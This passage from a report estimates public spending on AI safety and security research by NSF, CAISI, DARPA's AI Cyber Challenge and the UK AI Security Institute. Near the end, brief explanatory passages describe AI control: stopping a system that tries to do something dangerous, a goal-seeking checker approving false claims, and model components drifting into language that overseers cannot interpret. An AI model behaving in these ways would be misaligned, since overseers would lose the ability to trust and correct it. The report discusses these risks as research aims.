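NSF announced a total for the first round, but the cost of the second has to be estimated. CPS-VO, an online catalogue of research on systems that combine computing with physical machinery, lists two of the second-round awards, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. One went to Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University for testing and repairing self-driving car software in near-collisions. The other, at Georgia Tech, is listed under the title *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. That project combines controllers that rely on an explicit model of how a system behaves with controllers that learn without one.

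Twelve of the 21 talks on the Philadelphia agenda match first-round projects by title or team. The other nine presumably came from the second round, which suggests that it had nine awards, the number NSF had planned for each year. Topics among those nine talks included robots that learn from human demonstrations how to help older people at home, and aligning an AI agent's behaviour with human norms.

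A reasonable estimate for the second round is about $9 million. Nine awards at the first round's average would cost $8.9 million, and subtracting the $10.9 million already awarded from NSF's planned total of $20 million leaves $9.1 million. The $10 million originally planned for the year is probably slightly high as an estimate. The whole programme probably cost between $20 million and $21 million.

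Some of this money was private. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. Good Ventures, the foundation named as the third partner, usually pays for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so its contribution is probably the same $5 million. That leaves $15 million to $16 million of public money, about three-quarters of the total, or $7.5 million to $8 million for each of the two fiscal years.

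NSF planned these as standard grants, which it normally commits in full at the start, so it probably committed the money in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Researchers are still spending it. NSF has since archived the call. The *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page lists no successor, and the 2025 workshop's programme included no announcement of another round. Researchers can still propose safety projects to NSF's general computer science programmes, but they compete there with proposals from every other area of computer science.

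NSF spent $635.65 million on AI of all kinds in fiscal 2024. Public funding for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was about 1.2 per cent of that. The true share for safety must be higher, because other NSF programmes support some work on robustness and understanding models, but NSF doesn't report that spending separately.

Congress hasn't finished the fiscal 2027 budget. Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against research cuts, compares the proposals in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The White House asked for about $3.96 billion for the whole of NSF, 55 per cent below the $8.75 billion enacted for 2026, and wanted to concentrate the money on AI, quantum technology and a few other priorities. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $7 billion, and the Senate's bill proposed about $8.83 billion.

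Under the White House plan, keeping AI research at its 2024 level would take 16 per cent of NSF's budget, compared with about 7 per cent of the 2026 budget. AI research overall might come through such a cut fairly well, but safety research could still lose out, because money prioritised for AI can just as easily go to building more capable systems or AI tools for scientists.

University researchers also lack computing power, because a million-dollar grant that pays several people for three years leaves little for experiments on large models. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that shares computing power and data with researchers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as worrying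 that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The resource would let researchers do more with their safety grants, but it would not provide income to a company that already has its own data centres.

### A testing centre that keeps changing its name

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it in 2025 and describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

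The center has since changed its name again. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had that title by the end of September 2026. The budget documents still use CAISI, so the shorter name is easier to follow.

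CAISI's budget is small. Federal Budget IQ reports that for fiscal 2026 Congress directed at least $55 million to AI work at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, including up to $10 million for CAISI. The remaining $45 million or more covers NIST's other AI work, such as standards and measurement. Some of that work is assurance research, but Congress didn't specify how much.

Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million in fiscal 2026, even though the agency's main research account rose by $392 million to about $1.25 billion. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $405.3 million of that total went to projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them outside NIST.

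For fiscal 2027 the White House wants to cut the laboratory programmes further, to $729.2 million, while raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The extra $17 million would pay for analysing advanced Chinese models and testing commercial AI systems, including for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. The request also links the increase to the spread of American AI abroad and to "marketplace dominance", so not all of it would count as safety research. The $11 million starting figure comes from Gates and Szakal, who don't explain why it is $1 million above the limit set by Congress.

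### The bills to raise its budget

No law specifically establishes CAISI. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would do so and change the centre's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all, although the section creating the centre would expire five years after enactment.

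The committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but several members thought $20 million was too low. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called the sum "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favoured a larger sum but didn't want the argument to endanger the bill. They put off the decision until the bill is ready for a vote by the full House.

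Even the $20 million would only be an authorization. The amounts under discussion differ by a factor of ten:

| Proposal or decision | CAISI, $ million a year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | up to 10 | Law |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | 28 | Request to Congress |
| H.R. 9363 | 20 | Approved by committee in June |
| Obernolte's amendment | 100 | Withdrawn |

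The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft fiscal 2027 bill covering NIST and NSF on 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields of research that the bill would support at the two agencies. The committee had not yet amended the bill or voted on it. Meanwhile, a continuing resolution is funding the government until 11 December, which probably means about $10 million a year for CAISI.

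### What the centre can do with $10 million

The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has held both jobs since then.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began to ask why it no longer released reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The Associated Press compared the centre's testing to the work of federal car-safety researchers, who crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public, so buyers and rival manufacturers can learn from the results. An unpublished model test can still help an agency or the developer, but outside researchers can't check it or build on it.

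Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear political pressure will alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement. The administration has so far relied mainly on a voluntary pact under which AI companies police themselves, and it hasn't explained how it will monitor them.

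H.R. 9363 would let the centre's director decide whether to release an evaluation, so the centre would not have to publish again. The bill would bar it from publishing a company's information without the company's consent. It would also allow special pay for no more than 15 technical experts, with a pay cap tied to the vice president's salary. Leading researchers at frontier labs can earn far more than that cap. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 experts but withdrew that amendment too.

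CAISI cannot be spending much on outside research. If each employee costs $250,000 to $300,000 a year in pay and benefits, the range assumed earlier for TrojAI's senior researchers, $10 million covers 33 to 40 people and leaves nothing for computing or offices. A smaller staff would free some money for contracts, but neither NIST's budget presentation nor H.R. 9363 sets any aside for them. The "collaborative research" in the request could mean only that companies give CAISI access to their models and each side pays its own costs.

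The bill's list of duties covers evaluations, standards, measurement research and comparisons with foreign AI. It includes no grant programme. The director is to consult universities, small businesses and nonprofits, but the bill has no provision for paying them. A general clause lets the director take other necessary action, which might include hiring outside testers. Even if the centre received $100 million a year, a lab hoping to fund itself through such contracts would depend on the director's decision to offer them.

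## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

From August 2023 to August 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. It offered $29.5 million in prizes, or a little under $15 million a year. That is nearly twice the public funding for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants.

The contest dealt with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Banks, hospitals and power companies depend on it, but many open-source projects have little money and few people to look for flaws.

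### What the systems had to do

DARPA called the entries cyber reasoning systems. For each flaw, a system had to produce a proof of vulnerability and a patch. The proof is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. The patch is a change to the code that prevents this without breaking the program's normal functions. Requiring proofs keeps out false alarms, since anyone can run the input and see whether the program crashes.

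*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by some of its organizers and competitors, describes two main ways of finding flaws. All seven finalists used fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program repeatedly with slightly altered inputs, keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code, and waits for a crash. Fuzzing works badly on a program that accepts only strictly formatted files, because the program immediately rejects nearly every randomly altered file. Most teams therefore also used large language models, which can read the code, work out the format and write a short script that generates a suitable file. When a model's file came close to triggering a flaw but failed, some systems gave it to the fuzzer as a new starting point.

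To repair a flaw, a language model examined the crash and the surrounding code and proposed a patch. The system then rebuilt the program and reran the input that had caused the crash, usually along with the project's own tests. If the patch failed, the model received the error and tried again.

### The semifinal

Registration opened in December 2023. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) offered up to seven small businesses $1 million each, replacing an earlier plan to pay them through a federal research programme for small companies. DARPA judged these businesses on technical papers, before they had built their systems, so the awards were closer to research funding than to ordinary prizes. Other teams could enter an open track by submitting a five-page technical plan, but received no money at that stage.

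The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organizers planted 59 flaws in five widely used software projects, including the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and the database SQLite3. As with TrojAI's tampered models, the organizers knew the right answers because they had planted the flaws. Each team had four hours and a $100 budget per challenge, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

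Together the teams found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15. They also found a real bug in SQLite3. The top seven of the 42 teams each won $2 million and a place in the final. In return for the money, DARPA (2024) required each team to agree to release its system as open-source software after the final, so a company that hoped to sell its system would have to compete with a free copy.

### The final and its scoring

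The final had three unscored practice rounds and one scored round, which lasted about 143 hours. The teams could not touch their systems during the scored round. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. In some challenges a system had to search a whole project, and in others only a recent change to the code. The organizers also gave the systems 13 bug reports to assess, five of which were false.

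| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---:|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 |
| Patch | 6 |
| Verdict on a bug report | 1 |
| Bundle linking the findings about one flaw | 7 |

A patch was worth three times as many points as a proof because it saves developers more work. A bundle with a wrong link lost points because it would send a developer looking in the wrong place.

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value over time:

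Score = maximum points × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

Teams had 12 hours to search a whole project, so a patch submitted after six hours earned 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. The organizers then multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team lost almost nothing if 90 per cent of its submissions were accurate, about 6 per cent of its score if half were, and 13 per cent if 40 per cent were. The formula allowed teams to experiment but discouraged them from submitting guesses in bulk.

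The organizers also changed how they judged patches. In the semifinal, a team could patch only flaws that its own system had found, which disadvantaged teams that were good at patching flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs, so a patch that stopped one crash but left another route to the same flaw would fail.

### What the teams found

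Accounts of the final differ on how many challenges and planted flaws there were. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Carney's slides for the award ceremony, gives 53 challenges and 70 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the 70 to 63, but it also refers to "63 challenges". Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the organizers' database, found that there were 53 challenges, five of which the organizers left unscored because they hadn't supplied the test programs needed for fuzzing. The other 48 contained a total of 63 planted flaws, though some contained none.

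The teams therefore found 54 of 63 planted flaws, a better result than the 54 of 70 announced at the ceremony.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Better technology probably explains much of the improvement, but the finalists also had three practice rounds before the final and a budget of about $2,500 per challenge, compared with $100 in the semifinal.

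DARPA also reported 18 flaws that nobody had planted, with patches for 11. Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched. Woeste counts 27 in *Hack to the Future*, a retrospective from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, and a security firm reproduced all of them. Some were of little security value, however. The developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect errors when it processes a file, so they didn't regard such errors as security flaws. Other projects had already fixed their flaws by the time the firm checked them.

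### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219.4, and Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, came third with 210.7. The other four teams scored between 9.6 and 153.7.

Team Atlanta led mostly because its system kept running. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third phase, or from Theori's after the fourth. The last-place system, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

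Theori finished third, behind Trail of Bits, because it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits about 220. The lost points cost Theori $1.5 million, the difference between the second and third prizes.

The scores are therefore a poor measure of how good each team's methods were. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but earned only 14.2 points for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them. Many of the study's authors come from Georgia Tech and may be inclined to admire reliability, but the activity records and the penalties support their explanation.

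Zhang and colleagues also tested how difficult the planted flaws were. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. They then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, a working proof for each flaw, and it produced a correct patch for 33. These tests were easier than the contest, where a system had to find the flaw first and manage dozens of jobs at once. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

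Language models still made a difference. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, 15 of them in challenges limited to a recent code change. Many of the 22 could be triggered only by an input that random changes would almost never produce, such as a PDF containing a correctly formatted form.

Incorrect patches were the most serious weakness. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic test. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Other patches limited the number of repetitions in an endless loop without fixing its cause. Patch accuracy varied widely among the finalists. It was 100 per cent for Shellphish, a university team that filtered its patches strictly, and 84 per cent for Team Atlanta, but 32 per cent for Theori and 23 per cent for the team behind FuzzingBrain.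 Generating Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, but checking them and the patches from a second repair program took two person-weeks.

### The prize money and the computing bill

When DARPA launched the contest, Breaking Defense reported almost $20 million in prizes. DARPA later raised the total by adding two more semifinal prizes and turning the small-business funding into prizes.

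| Prizes | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Small businesses: seven of $1 million | 7.0 |
| Semifinal: seven of $2 million | 14.0 |
| Final: $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | 8.5 |
| Total | 29.5 |
| Added in August 2025 for putting the systems to use | 1.4 |

ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, joined in March 2024. DARPA (2024) described its contribution as an "additional $20 million" to reward top performers and help bring the technology into health care. The prize pool stayed at $29.5 million, the total DARPA had announced three months earlier, so the $20 million should not be added to it. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* confirms that the $20 million covered both prizes and putting the systems to use. ARPA-H probably paid for some of the prizes that DARPA had already promised, but neither agency's announcements give the split.

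The public cost was therefore at least $30.9 million, counting the prizes and the $1.4 million added at the end. If all of ARPA-H's money was added to the original prizes and included the $1.4 million, the cost was about $50 million. Over two years, that is $15 million to $25 million a year. Woeste gives the prize pot as $30.5 million, close to the lower figure.

Both figures leave out the cost of running the contest, which is not given in DARPA's announcements. The organizers had to write most of the planted flaws by hand, run several rounds on cloud computers and check the results, so the full cost must have been higher.

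Carney put the seven finalists' combined spending on running their systems in the scored round at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. The prizes were worth about 80 times as much. They had to reward roughly two years of skilled work, including that of teams that won nothing. A prize large enough to pay a small team well would cover very little of a frontier lab's computing bill.

Carney also gave a cost of about $152 per successful task. A task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle, so $152 was not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. Dividing the $359,000 total by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This figure is rough, because several teams often worked on the same flaw and the total also covers the search for real ones.

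### Who was selling and who was giving

No frontier lab was among the seven finalists, but DARPA (2025) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in credits for their models for the final, or $50,000 per team. These three companies and Microsoft had also given each team $5,000 in credits for the semifinal. Microsoft's credits were for cloud computing.

The three donations for the final come to $1.05 million, less than 4 per cent of the original prize money. According to the spending records in Zhang and colleagues' study, the finalists used only a small part of this in the scored round: about $55,000 of Anthropic's models, $20,000 of OpenAI's and $5,000 of Google's. They also needed credits for development and practice. If Anthropic had charged full price, it would have earned only about $55,000 from the main event of a $29.5 million government programme.

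The government was therefore paying university researchers and security companies for their ideas and engineering, while the frontier labs donated access to their models. The labs presumably gained publicity and useful evidence about how their models performed. The government might have been willing to pay for the models, but this kind of research used them so little that charging for it would hardly have mattered.

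### Is it AI safety research?

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) presented the contest as part of a broader commitment to developing AI "safely and responsibly". This is weak evidence that the contest counts as AI safety research, since an administration can attach a popular label to almost any AI programme.

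A better argument for counting the challenge as safety spending is that it could reduce harm from AI. Attackers and defenders can both use capable models to search open-source code for flaws. If defenders repair the flaws first, an attacker's model will do less damage, even if its safeguards have failed completely. People who fund safety research to reduce harm from AI might therefore get good value from patching a hospital's software, and might get it sooner than from research on a model's goals, where progress is harder to measure.

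The argument against counting the contest as AI safety research is that nothing in it required an AI system to become safer. DARPA's *AIxCC* page gives the aim as protecting "the software critical to all Americans". Teams earned points for accurate findings and good repairs, not for making the language models honest, controllable or difficult to misuse. Attackers could also use a system that finds flaws automatically. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the ability to repair flaws favours defenders.

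The disagreement is about whether safety research means making AI systems safer or making the world safer from them. The contest doesn't fit the middle definition adopted earlier because it protected ordinary programs, so it belongs only in the widest total. The evidence on incorrect patches is a partial exception, since it is relevant to how far people can trust AI-written code, but it was a small part of what the money paid for.

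### From the contest to late 2026

The teams released their code as required, but few people could use it. *OSS-CRS*, a March 2026 paper by Chin, Kim and colleagues, found that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams, though the version presented that August said this only of "the majority" of them. Most of the systems depended on a cloud setup that the organizers had shut down after the final. Researchers also could not easily separate parts of any system and combine them with another team's. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage (about 46 terabytes), which put it out of reach of a volunteer with one computer.

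Chin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Team Atlanta's winning system, built a common framework that runs such systems on an ordinary machine and limits what they spend on language models. They used it to move Team Atlanta's system off its old cloud setup and found ten new bugs in eight projects. Woeste reports that the total later reached 25 bugs in 16 projects. The FuzzingBrain team found 62 bugs in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. The framework and the FuzzingBrain team's tool now belong to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed group that advised the contest.

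Theori turned its work into a commercial product, Xint. DARPA has since selected Xint to look for flaws in messaging apps used by the US military, according to a company press release, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026). The contest led to further government business for Theori, but Theori is a specialist security firm selling a security tool.

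Frontier labs now do this work on a much larger scale than the contest did. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a single run in which the company's system validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. Each flaw let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control over it. OpenAI had no prize to compete for, and the run cost $1.2 million at the company's own model prices, or about $1,270 per flaw. That total is more than three times what all seven finalists together spent in the scored round.

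Many open-source projects now receive more bug reports than they can check, so finding flaws is no longer their main difficulty. Chin and colleagues note that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

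DARPA's decision to score patches above proofs looks sensible in hindsight, but AI-written patches still need expert review. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two frontier models from 2026 on six serious, complicated flaws. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs, often fixing only some of the vulnerable code or changing how the program behaved.

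Maintainers need money for this checking and repair, and frontier labs have again contributed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services together gave $12.5 million to help open-source projects fix security flaws faster.

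## The UK AI Security Institute and its grant schemes since 2023

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has several times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart. It tests and studies advanced models and also gives grants to outside researchers. Its largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, funds only alignment research, which was at most a small part of the American programmes.

### A budget cut and a late increase

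The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. An early profile on GrantForward, a database of research grants, describes this sum as initial funding. It also lists more than 30 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. The £1.5 billion is the value of national facilities, not money the institute could spend.

British governments usually set departments' budgets several years ahead in a spending review. The June 2025 review gave AISI £240 million, or 12 per cent of the £2 billion set aside for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published plans to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025).

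According to a footnote, the £60 million reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". It is still a 9 per cent cash cut from £66 million, and DSIT doesn't explain how the institute would do the same work for less. Perhaps the £66 million included some one-off costs. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the cut will be 16 per cent in real terms, because £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what £55.4 million bought in 2025/26. With 3 per cent inflation, it would be 19 per cent. DSIT also warned that it might move money between years or programmes.

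The plan lasted about a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the chancellor, John Healey, included the money in his Budget four days later. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives earlier security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as part of the background to the increase. It converts the £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound, the rate used for all sterling conversions below.

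The Treasury did not say what period the £120 million covers, although it did for some other items in the package, such as £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). If AISI receives the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year, or to £90 million if the money also covers 2026/27. Even £90 million in 2029/30 would be worth about a quarter more than the 2025/26 budget after inflation of 2 per cent a year, so the planned cut has become a substantial increase.

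### Staff, computing and outside research

DSIT's table gives one figure for the whole institute, so any division of the £66 million is an estimate. AISI says it has recruited over 100 technical staff. If it employs 100 to 150 of them at £150,000 each, including pensions and employer's taxes, and another 50 to 100 people at £80,000, staff would cost £19 million to £31 million a year.

The three grant schemes described below probably cost the public another £8 million to £12 million a year while they overlap. Some of that comes from other public bodies, so AISI's own share is smaller. This leaves roughly £23 million to £39 million for computing, offices, security and any testing AISI buys from outside companies.

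| Estimated use of the 2025/26 budget | £ million | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff | 19–31 | 29–47% |
| Grants to outside researchers | 8–12 | 12–18% |
| Computing, testing contracts and everything else | 23–39 | 35–59% |

The last line is the least certain, because AISI's access to national supercomputers should reduce its computing bill, but testing the newest commercial models can use a lot of paid computing. A company hoping to sell model tests to AISI would compete with the institute's own staff, whose main job is running such tests.

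### Two small grant schemes

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funded research on how AI affects the systems people depend on, such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. Testing a model on its own can miss problems that arise once thousands of organizations use it. If many banks relied on the same model to decide when to sell, for instance, they might all sell at once. The scheme therefore encouraged researchers to work with policymakers and industry.

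The government announced the scheme at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and AISI later chose 20 projects. AISI's *Grants* gives the number of projects but not their cost. If the grants were about as large as those in AISI's next scheme, £50,000 to £200,000 each, they would have cost £1 million to £4 million in total.

The next scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025. The UK government described it as a £5 million programme covering threats such as the misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems. Some of the work was on safeguards, which stop a model from helping with things like cyberattacks, and on how attackers get round them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, also named alignment and human oversight as key open questions, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund therefore fits the middle definition of safety research, though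 some projects may fit the narrow one.

The £5 million is enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000, or 100 at the minimum of £50,000. Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply, but companies could not. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then worked with a "research sponsor" from AISI to improve their full proposals.

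The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays these grants monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. A university can easily pay a researcher's salary for a month and claim it back. An organization without reserves would find this harder, although AISI may make one advance payment in exceptional cases. AISI also favours research that would not happen without the grant. This is a sensible use of public money, but it makes the grants a poor way to fund safety work that an organization already does.

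### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It offered larger grants than the Challenge Fund, from £50,000 to £1 million, with the possibility of more. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, as well as venture capital from private investors for companies with commercial ideas about alignment. The venture capital doesn't belong in a total of public research spending because investors expect a return on it.

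The project asked researchers to work on two problems. The first, often called control, is how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it is trying to. The second is how to build a system that doesn't try. Solving the second would make the first less urgent, but nobody can yet check a model's aims reliably enough to do without control measures.

Unlike NSF's safety programme and the Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project accepted applications from companies, so a frontier lab could in principle have applied. For-profit applicants would face additional terms set by the funders, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provides for monthly payment in arrears, as in the Challenge Fund.

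AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The published timetable allowed one week between the 10 September deadline and the first decisions, which suggests that AISI had expected far fewer. Its staff judged each application on relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the strength of the team. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants refine their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

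The project funded 60 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, compared with 59 per cent of those shortlisted. The number of rejected applications suggests that the field could absorb more money, but it doesn't show how good those applications were.

Decisions were due in November 2025, but the government announced the grants on 20 February 2026, at the end of an AI summit in India. By then new backers had raised the fund to over £27 million. That is an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, if all of it went to them.

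### Three of the projects

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI to address a problem with how language models learn. They learn from text written by people, who lie, boast, argue and pursue their own interests, and a model that learns to imitate this text may pick up the behaviour along with the facts.

Scientist AI keeps track of where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it. It could treat a sentence on a web page as evidence that somebody wrote it, without treating it as true. The design also divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so it should judge claims without pursuing goals of its own. A checker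 with goals might approve a false claim that served those goals.

People can supervise the exchange only if its words reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. This is a weakness in the design, because two components trained together could come to use ordinary words in ways that people can't interpret. Researchers would have to test for this as well as for correct answers.

(Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its research focus.)

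Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues approach alignment as economists. Their field, mechanism design, studies how to write rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because a lower bid can only lose them a purchase they wanted and a higher bid can only win them one they'll regret. The seller can therefore rely on the bids without knowing whether the bidders are honest people.

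AI developers would like rules with the same property, because they can't be sure what a model's aims are. The economists are studying how a system's behaviour changes as it adapts to its users' preferences, and how much capability a developer gives up to gain safety. They also study "memory design", since a developer can choose what an AI system remembers, which an employer can't do with an employee. A system that forgets each conversation can't carry a plan from one to the next, but it will also be less useful for long projects. The theory is difficult to apply to a new model because it usually assumes that the designer knows roughly what the participants might want and what they can do, and the developer may know neither.

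Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the training process. A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Many different sets of weights can give equally low errors, and developers using today's methods find it hard to predict which set training will reach. Two models with the same test scores could therefore behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover.

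Ordinary training is like a ball rolling downhill with friction, across a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. The ball stops in a valley that depends on where it started and how it was pushed. The Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving. Its position follows a known probability distribution, which lets the researchers calculate how likely it is to end up in each kind of place. They hope to use this to steer training towards better-aligned solutions. They plan to test the method at a meaningful scale and find out whether changing the model's architecture makes the method faster.

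Even if the method works and makes training more predictable, the developer must still recognize which solutions are aligned.

None of the three projects requires owning a frontier model. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a reason to fund such work outside the labs. Frontier labs have an advantage in research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing, but OpenAI doesn't think they have one in many kinds of conceptual and theoretical work. If that is right, the Alignment Project mostly pays for research that a government can buy more cheaply from a university than from a lab.

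### Who paid for it

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the fund. It had no influence over which projects won. Its money paid for more of the proposals that reviewers had already assessed, and the charity Renaissance Philanthropy helped to administer the grant.

The other contributions are harder to separate. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* names public backers from Britain, Canada and Australia, along with Microsoft, AWS, Anthropic and several charities and investment funds, but gives an amount only for OpenAI. The £15 million announced at the launch may include the £5 million of AWS credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic was also providing computing resources.

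Subtracting OpenAI's grant from the £27 million leaves at most £21.4 million of public money. If the total includes the AWS credits, subtracting those too leaves £16.4 million, some of which came from the other private backers. A reasonable guess for the public contribution is £10 million to £15 million, or £5 million to £7.5 million a year if the researchers spend it over two years.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are therefore contributing to this scheme rather than earning money from it, much as they donated credits to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. In the October 2026 Budget package, OpenAI and Anthropic did the same on a larger scale, offering up to £200 million in model credits to a new biosecurity initiative, more than the government's own £165 million. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, but the government might otherwise have paid for them.

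### The second round

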